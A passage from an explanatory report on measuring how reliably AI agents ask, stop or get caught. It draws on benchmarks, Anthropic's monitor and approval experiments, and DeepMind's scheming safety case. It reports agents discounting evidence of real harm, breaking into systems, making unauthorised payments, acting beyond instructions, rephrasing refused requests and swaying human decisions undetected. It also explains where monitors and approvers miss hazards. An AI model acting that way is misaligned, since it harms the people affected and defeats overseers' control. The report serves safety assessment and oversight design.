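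Anthropic's researchers then showed each piece of evidence, without the rest of the task, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. So the model could recognise the warning signs, but it discounted them when they gave it reason to stop a task it had already started. When the researchers edited the record to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

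In another case, a different model eventually concluded that the systems were real and stopped at once. This may have been luck, since the model carried on in most of the researchers' reruns. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the fourth case, which Anthropic has examined in less depth, the model broke into other systems after it was unable to abort its task. A model can act on a decision to stop only if the software around it provides a way to do so.

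Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious case. The model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The models were asked for an attack and ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these figures are not miss rates for an office assistant. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The results do show that an assessor can't treat a model's awareness of danger as independent of the task it is trying to finish.

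### How reliably models ask, wait or stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to go ahead in one and wrong in the other. Across 17 models, the average agent held back, by refusing or asking a question, in 59% of the tasks where it should have, and the best did so in 79%.

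The other 41% of runs vary in severity. In about 18% of all runs, the agent took no harmful action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In about 22%, it delivered a result it should have withheld or took an action it should not have taken. For a safety claim, m is therefore about 0.2 if a silent stop is harmless and about 0.4 if someone needed to know.

In most of these failures, the agent had the information it needed. Where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned it to the agent. Models that could complete the ordinary version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the version that called for it. Models also did not hold back more often when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report.

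Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask about gaps in their instructions. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave four models a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. The models asked about 14% to 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and the type of task, and only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a real gap. These gaps would spoil the work without necessarily endangering anyone, but an AI system needs the same skill to call a person when there is danger.

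In a side experiment on when an agent can ask questions, the best model found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the instructions. A company therefore can't replace calls to a person during the work with a single round of questions at the start.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action in each of 156 scenarios and let them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where a majority of the three human annotators would not have. These figures are rough because the annotators were computer science students who agreed only moderately with one another.

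Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with tools. Every model asked a person less often than when it had only judged the proposed action, and one went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A supplier who offers a questionnaire as evidence that its model asks when it should has probably overstated how often the model will ask.

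In the same study, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice 97% to 100% of the time when a written rule settled whether to ask. All six of their errors in these cases were unnecessary questions. "Ask before deleting any table in the live database" is therefore a much better instruction than "ask if you are unsure". It still fails if the model mistakes the live database for the test copy, because the model will then conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

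Some missed calls come from a poor sense of the odds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which a model should ask. It should do so when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a call ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is 20 times as bad as a call to a person, the model should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 95%. A model that is right 85% of the time but estimates its chance at 97% will act alone, and its expected loss will be 0.15 × 20 = 3 times that of a call. In experiments on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, eight models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to ask ranged from about 53% to over 90%, and model size did not predict it.

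Training can correct this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught one small model to write out the cost calculation, and it then chose almost perfectly, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure for each case. Without it, the model made up its own figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An agent about to delete a database rarely receives a reliable estimate of the chance that it has the right database.

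### Triggers outside the model

A model's mistake can also stop it from calling a person, so a company can use a trigger that the mistake does not affect. The usual options are fixed permission rules, spending limits and a separate monitor, and each detects different things.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Vague instructions and odd situations that nobody listed in advance | Cases that its own mistake makes look ordinary |
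| Fixed permission rule | Every attempt at a listed action or on a listed resource | Unlisted actions, and harm inside a permitted program |
| Spending limit | Large payments, and many small ones if it counts the total | A small payment to the wrong person, and harm that costs no money |
| Monitor that reads the commands | Commands that go beyond what the user asked for | Effects that the command's text does not reveal |
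| Monitor that observes a trial run | Hidden changes to files and attempts to connect elsewhere | Effects that appear later or only outside the trial environment |

A fixed rule works regardless of the model's reasoning, as long as ordinary software enforces it, but the same command can do different things. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a standard command for clearing out temporary files deletes only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another project that is configured differently. A rule that matches the wording of commands has to allow the command in both projects or block it in both. Restricting what the agent can reach is safer, for example by giving it a database account that can't delete tables.

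Users can also weaken the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. An assessor should therefore inspect the rules in force on users' machines, not just the ones the product shipped with.

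A spending limit mainly caps the size of a loss. Liu and colleagues describe three models that tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Two models, including one of those three, made unauthorised transfers of $500. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the $5,000,000 transfers but not the $500 ones. If payments were also limited to $1,000 a day in total, an agent that nobody checks from Friday evening to Monday morning could lose a few thousand dollars at most, but it could still damage a database.

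A separate monitor can detect dangers that nobody listed. Claude Code's monitor is a second language model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous step. This is a sensible precaution. Anthropic later ran a different type of monitor, which does read the model's reasoning, on the most serious of the four incidents. That monitor missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

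The Claude Code monitor let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Later versions did better on different tests. The monitor missed 11% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

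Checking a command's text is not enough when the harm is in the program it starts. Wu and colleagues built tests in which a harmless-looking request runs a tool that also destroys a file. With five systems that judge the command's text, 63% to 94% of the tasks ended in harm. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, sends a record of the changes to a separate model, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. With this system, 8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless versions of these tasks. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the trial run and delayed the damage until afterwards.

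Having a separate model judge the report matters. Another system in the comparison showed the agent the changes its own command had made and relied on the agent to undo them. In 36 of 102 runs the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm.

A company can combine an outside trigger with the model's own judgement. If the model fails to ask in 20% of hazardous cases and a monitor misses 17% of those, nobody is called in 0.2 × 0.17 = 3.4% of hazardous cases. If the person fails one time in ten, the total probability of failure is 0.13, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 7.7. Multiplying the two rates is more defensible here than usual, because Anthropic measured the 17% on actions an agent had already attempted. But somebody noticed all 52 cases in that sample, so it would exclude mistakes subtle enough to escape both the agent and the people around it. The monitor also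 comes from the same developer as the agent and may be prone to the same misreadings. If it missed half of the cases in which the model failed to ask, the factor would drop to about 5.

### AI technology classes and SILs

These figures leave open whether a model's trigger can have a SIL at all. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes according to how developers can show that it is safe enough for its purpose:

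- Class I: they can develop and review it with the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: the existing standards are not sufficient, and nobody can identify a set of methods that would make up the difference.

The class depends on both the technology and its use. A short decision tree that an engineer can read from top to bottom would probably be class I.

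IEC's draft of Part 1 for the third edition of IEC 61508 builds on these classes. It applies to class I software as it stands, and to class II only with additional requirements from TS 22440, a companion specification. It does not include class III. The draft of Part 3, IEC's software volume, mentions class III but does not make clear whether its requirements apply to that class, so an assessor will have to check the published text. The companion specification was also unfinished in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April.

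A general-purpose language model that judges when to call a person fits class III best. Nobody can write a full specification of the situations in which it should ask, and its answers depend on things that should not matter. In Pochampally's experiments, rephrasing a question in an equivalent form changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. The case for class II would be stronger for a model trained for one narrow trigger, with a fixed list of inputs and a written rule.

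If the trigger falls outside the standard, so does any safety function that depends on it, because a SIL applies to the whole function. Training the approver or improving the notification software does not change this. Even if the standard covered the trigger, the measured miss rates would rule out a SIL for most of the models in these studies. SIL 1 requires a PFD below 0.1 for the whole function, and most of the models missed more than 10% of cases, before counting any failures by the person called.

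Suppliers may try to get round the problem by pointing to the hardware. According to a note in IEC's draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs AI software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its model runs on SIL 2 hardware. That rating means the processor is unlikely to fail dangerously, but it is no evidence that the model will ask a person before it deletes the wrong database.

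A more promising route is to have conventional software require a person's approval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the guidance volume of TS 22440, covers both AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that protects a system using AI. In the second arrangement, the assessor treats the model as a source of demands on the safety function, like the operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank. Suppose the database server will not delete a live table until an approver has entered a code. If this check fails once in 1,000 attempts and the approver fails one time in ten, the combined probability of failure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.1, so the risk reduction factor is back to about 10. The model may still ask about other things, which helps with hazards nobody thought to list, but the company should not count its questions as risk reduction.

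### What a pause leaves behind

An agent that calls for help usually stops and waits. If the hazard is something the agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, not doing it is a safe state and the agent can wait all weekend. Waiting may not be safe if the agent has already started.

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records to a new database while the company's website still uses the old one, and it stops after 600,000 to ask about a formatting problem. If it has only copied records, the pause just delays the migration. If it has been deleting each batch from the old database after copying it, 60% of customers are now missing from the website. If it locked the old database to keep the records from changing, nobody can place an order until someone answers. The agent asks for help in the same way in all three cases, so an assessor who looked only at the request and the approver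 would rate them equally.

Which case applies depends on the order of the steps. A safe migration copies everything, checks the copy, switches the website over and deletes the old records last, so the agent can stop at almost any point. The agent should also ask any questions before the first step it can't undo. Liu and colleagues report that seven models reasonably pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a customer's flight contradicted each other, but only after they had cancelled the flight.

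When an agent has to stop halfway, the obvious remedy is to return to the starting point. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate rollback operation that restores an earlier checkpoint and compensates for each step that has already taken effect, for example by refunding a payment. A request that nobody answers in time can trigger this rollback, which gives the agent a default for when nobody responds. Few systems can do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still.

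Rollback can also do damage. If the website switched to the new database six hours ago and has taken 50 orders an hour since then, restoring the old one loses 300 orders. The loss grows the longer the person takes to answer, so a rollback triggered automatically after a fixed number of hours may no longer be the safest choice.

A backup is often the simplest way to make a pause safe. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a command for updating a database would also have deleted three of its tables. Their system blocked the command because a trial run had shrunk the database. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. With the backup, it could have stopped at any later step without losing data.

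Software that ends the agent's process needs the same scrutiny. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the Claude Code monitor stops the agent and calls the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program terminates instead. Termination protects against further harmful commands, but whether it leaves a safe state depends on what the agent was doing at the time, which the monitor's rule doesn't consider.

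Stopping is never a safe state for some hazards, because the agent did not create them. Suppose someone tells an assistant late at night that they are thinking of suicide, and the assistant passes the conversation to a support team and stops replying. The person is still in danger while they wait. If the team works from nine to five on weekdays, it is available for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a call at a random time reaches nobody 76% of the time. If the assistant also fails to recognise 20% of such messages, the total probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, even if the staff never make a mistake.

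A message that "someone will be with you shortly" can make matters worse, because the user may wait for a reply when they could have phoned a crisis line. The message announcing the handover should give the numbers of the emergency services and of a crisis line open at that hour, and say truthfully when a member of staff will read the conversation. The assistant should keep replying in the meantime. In this situation the fallback has to begin at once, before it is clear whether the person called will answer.

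## How people answer requests from AI systems

Even if an AI agent asks for approval every time it should, the outcome depends on the person who reads the request. The HEART method put the error probability of an approver who answers 50 requests a day at about 0.09, equivalent to a risk reduction factor of 11. In experiments published in 2026, people wrongly approved 24% to 86% of such requests.

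### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is hazardous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A user who refused 3% of requests at random would match the reported rate and approve 97% of the hazardous requests.

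OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that can give this permission in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed permission, and the model approved 713. So even a reviewer that examines every request may approve 99% of them.

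Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference is weak evidence about danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

Approval rates also leave out actions that agents take without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If hazardous actions are equally common with checks on and off, and the approver fails one time in ten when checks are on, the total probability of failure is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The risk reduction factor is then about 3, even if the company's tests measured its approvers' failure rate accurately. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and attributes 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without prompts.

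Experienced users rely on approvals even less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is harder to credit, because no request alerts the user, who must act before the command finishes, to the dangerous moment.

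### Three experiments on wrong approvals

To measure how often people miss a hazard, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

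The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also published the result when announcing that it was replacing manual approval with an automatic monitor, so it had an interest in the outcome. Real users may well do better, but they would have to fail about one-ninth as often as the testers to justify a risk reduction factor of 10.

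Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the request.

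Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a request few people would consider hazardous, and this raises the overall figure. Without that request, the approval rate falls to 32%.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. For one group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Another group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. That group saw a different selection of requests, so the 67% is not strictly comparable, but neither method made people more careful. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence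 for a safety claim.

The third experiment tested whether better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

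Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the command | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Command details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

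The improvement from the first row to the third is large, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance because only 20 people used each interface. Even with the best interface, approvers let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, the same number as with the plain log.

### Automation bias, habit and missing information

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough, is a common explanation for wrong approvals. But people also approve harmful requests for other reasons, and an assessor needs to know which reason applies because the remedies differ.

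Missing information accounts for much of the problem. Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by changing only what people saw. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, and a warning about automation bias would not tell users what that is.

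Habit is the most likely reason that refusals in Anthropic's experiment fell as sessions got longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, lists possible reasons for repeated approvals other than growing trust, including fatigue, habit and the need to keep work moving. If so, a tool that stops asking because a user has repeatedly approved the same kind of action may be responding to the user's tiredness.

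People show automation bias when they approve an action because an AI system proposed it. None of the three experiments can isolate this effect, since none had a group that judged the same actions without an AI proposing them. They measure the total failure rate, which a safety claim needs, but they can't show how much it would fall if people trusted the system less.

### Twenty requests a day

An error rate has to be multiplied by the number of hazardous requests. Suppose an agent sends 20 requests a day, one in 100 is hazardous, and the person wrongly approves one hazardous request in ten:

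- Hazardous requests: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day
- Wrong approvals: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days
- Per hour: 0.02 ÷ 24 = 8.3 × 10⁻⁴

The upper limit of the SIL 1 band is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, so this approver is about 80 times over it. The hourly scale applies because the person faces 73 hazardous requests a year. With the error rates from the experiments, the same stream of requests gives worse results:

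| Share of hazardous requests approved | Source | Time between wrong approvals | Multiple of the SIL 1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Assumption | 50 days | 80 |
| 24% | Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 21 days | 200 |
| 40% | Yan, every action needs approval | 12 days | 340 |
| 55% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 9 days | 460 |
| 86% | Anthropic | 6 days | 720 |

The comparison assumes that every wrong approval causes the harm. If a backup reversed nine out of ten wrong deletions, the harm would occur a tenth as often. The comparison also spreads the failures over all 24 hours, and counting only an eight-hour working day would triple the multiple. The rate of one hazard in 100 is invented, and the result changes in proportion to it. Most importantly, a SIL makes sense only for serious harm, and a company may reasonably accept losing a few hours' work every 50 days.

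The assumptions would have to be very wrong for the person to meet the SIL 1 limit. With this many hazardous requests, the person could approve only about one in 830 of them, and HSE's best figure for an operator is one in 100. A person who fails one time in ten could meet the limit only if hazardous requests came less often than about once every 14 months.

### How approvers differ from alarm operators

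A trained operator who answers an alarm can be credited with a risk reduction factor of up to 10, but the conditions for that credit rarely hold for a person who approves an agent's requests.

| Condition | Operator of the petrol tank | Typical user of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the signal | An alarm usually means something is wrong | A request usually means that nothing is wrong |
| Defined action | Close the inlet valve | Decide whether the action is safe, with no written criteria |
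| Time | At least 15 minutes | No set limit, but people typically take 16 to 39 seconds |
| Training | Trained for this alarm | Often none |
| Drills | Practises the response and the company records the result | None |
| Effect of the response | The operator can see the level stop rising | The agent may try another route to the same result |

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit set by those refusals.

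In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that organisations must deliberately assign people to oversight, train them and give them the means to intervene. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it. A developer who clicks through prompts while trying to finish a feature fits that description, since nobody has appointed them as a safeguard and each refusal delays their own work.

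Appointing an expert does not solve the problem of limited time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who felt they had done better concentrated on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system was likely to get wrong.

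None of these studies compared trained with untrained approvers, so how much training would help is unknown. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were professionals and still had the highest failure rate. A company that trains its approvers can claim credit for the training once it has measured the benefit.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind relied on human oversight in a published safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled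 humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked that ability.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) present three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not hold. One is "unjustified reliance on human oversight." They point out that DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, what those reviewers may stop, or how quickly they can step in. AI systems can also produce more output than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

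The reviewers give two examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These cases show that ordinary oversight does not always stop severe harm, but they don't show how often it fails, because nobody has counted the dangerous changes it did stop.

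The more serious objection is that the oversight is not described. An assessor can't estimate a failure rate for an undefined task, and HEART, too, can only be applied once the task is specified. DeepMind's own experiments also cast doubt on the reviewers. In one, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. A reviewer is not independent of an AI system that can influence their judgement.

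DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses, including the possibility that people would trust AI systems more than colleagues and supervise them less, but argued that the case would still hold for the near future. It clarified the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but the published review does not include a reply. Barrett and colleagues applied the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one. The undefined oversight regime is a gap for later work if the case was exploratory research, but if DeepMind relied on it to deploy the model, it took credit for a human safeguard without giving a failure rate for it.

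### Scoring the person and the AI together

Some researchers argue that assessors should judge the person and the AI system as a pair. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to calling AI systems unsafe for identifying fewer than 70% of laboratory hazards. In a laboratory the AI would check for hazards alongside the researcher, and harm would occur only if both missed the same one. If the researcher catches 80% of hazards and the AI 70%, Radpour's table gives a joint probability of failure of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

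That multiplication assumes the two miss hazards independently. Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but the table does not include it. THERP's dependence formulas show how much it matters:

| Dependence between the errors | AI's miss rate on hazards the person misses | Both miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in Radpour's table | 30% | 6% | 17 |
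| Moderate | 40% | 8% | 12.5 |
| High | 65% | 13% | 7.7 |
| Complete | 100% | 20% | 5 |

The researcher alone has a factor of 5, missing 20% of hazards, so with complete dependence the AI adds nothing. It can even increase the share of hazards missed if having help makes people less vigilant. Suppose the researcher acts on every warning but checks less carefully when the AI gives none. The AI gives no warning for 30% of hazards. If the researcher misses more than two-thirds of those, the pair misses more than 20% of all hazards, which is worse than the researcher alone.

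Radpour expects the errors to be largely independent, because software does not get tired or bored. In a clinical study that Radpour cites, adding AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is some evidence of a benefit in practice.

Anthropic's experiment can be used to check directly whether human and monitor errors are independent, because its monitor judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers. The testers missed 910 and the monitor missed 116. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands. Based on the published counts, they missed 110 of the same commands.

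The testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed, which are the ones a human fallback needs to catch. Adding a human approver behind this monitor would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. The testers never saw the monitor's verdicts, so they were not deferring to it. Some commands were probably harder for both software and people to recognise as dangerous.

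Radpour's calculation also describes a different arrangement from an approval step, because in the laboratory the AI checks a person's work, while in an approval step a person checks the AI agent's work. A hazardous request reaches that person only after the agent has failed to avoid it. The agent's general accuracy determines how many such requests there are, but the person's failure rate has to be measured on those requests alone.

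### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce Article 14, which sets out the requirement. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

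- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item uses the same idea as functional safety. A stop button that leaves a database migration half finished would stop the system but might not satisfy the rest of the phrase.

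Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate for human overseers. An overseer who wrongly approves half of all hazardous outputs might still meet every item on its list, including awareness of automation bias, because a person can be aware of the bias and still act on it. A company therefore can't use compliance with Article 14 as evidence for a risk reduction factor.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the article also requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify each identification separately. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because the judgments of two people who look at the same match on the same screen are highly dependent.

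Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. A provider should check the amended Act for the date that applies to its product.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation can pass without its overseers catching any errors. A university that gave a qualified examiner 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers could probably satisfy every item.

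Auditors could instead watch overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they catch. This takes time and specialist skill, and the result may not carry over to another workplace or a later version of the system. To support a miss rate below 10%, an overseer must catch 29 errors without missing any. If one output in 100 is wrong, that means reviewing about 2,900 outputs, so auditors would have to plant errors.

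Some outputs have no agreed right answer. For example, whether a hiring recommendation is fair depends on which definition of fairness the auditor uses, and the definitions can conflict. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies its design after the fact.

### Designs that could earn credit

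An approval step can earn some credit if the company reduces the hazards before they reach the person. Removing only harmless requests does not reduce the hazards. If this cut the 20 requests a day to one, the person would still face 0.2 hazards a day. They might pay more attention, but Yan's results show that fewer requests do not guarantee this.

Limiting what the agent can reach reduces the hazards. Suppose the agent's database account can't delete live tables, its payments have a low cap, and it can send data only to approved addresses. If this leaves one request a day, and one in 500 of those is hazardous, the approver faces a hazardous request about once every 16 months, which is low demand mode. With a failure probability of 0.1, a harmful approval occurs about once in 14 years. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* similarly advises that if too many ordinary actions need review,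 the company should adjust the sandbox before it trains a reviewer to approve them.

Each remaining request should show the approver the exact action, the user's original instruction and the combined effect of the earlier steps, all taken from a record that the agent cannot edit. The approval should lapse if the agent then changes the command. Requests with these features produced the best result in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but the failure rate was still 24%, which supports a risk reduction factor of only about 4. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so approvers who rarely see an unsafe request may do worse.

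Software can also handle the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions or that it can't assess. In 120 attacks on one agent, the monitor reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 without human involvement. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person only the cases the monitor can't assess, with an explanation of what is missing. The company may then credit the person only for those cases.

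The planted requests that measure the approver's failure rate should include some whose danger comes from something several steps earlier, since people miss these even with good evidence. The company can plant them safely by changing only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did, so that nothing dangerous runs if the approver wrongly approves one.

If nobody answers, the request should expire as a refusal, unless the agent has left something half done. If an agent can keep rephrasing a harmful request, and the person wrongly approves one time in ten, the agent has a 27% chance of getting approval within three attempts. After a refusal, the software should therefore block the refused result for the rest of the task, whatever command the agent uses to reach it, unless the person lifts the block.
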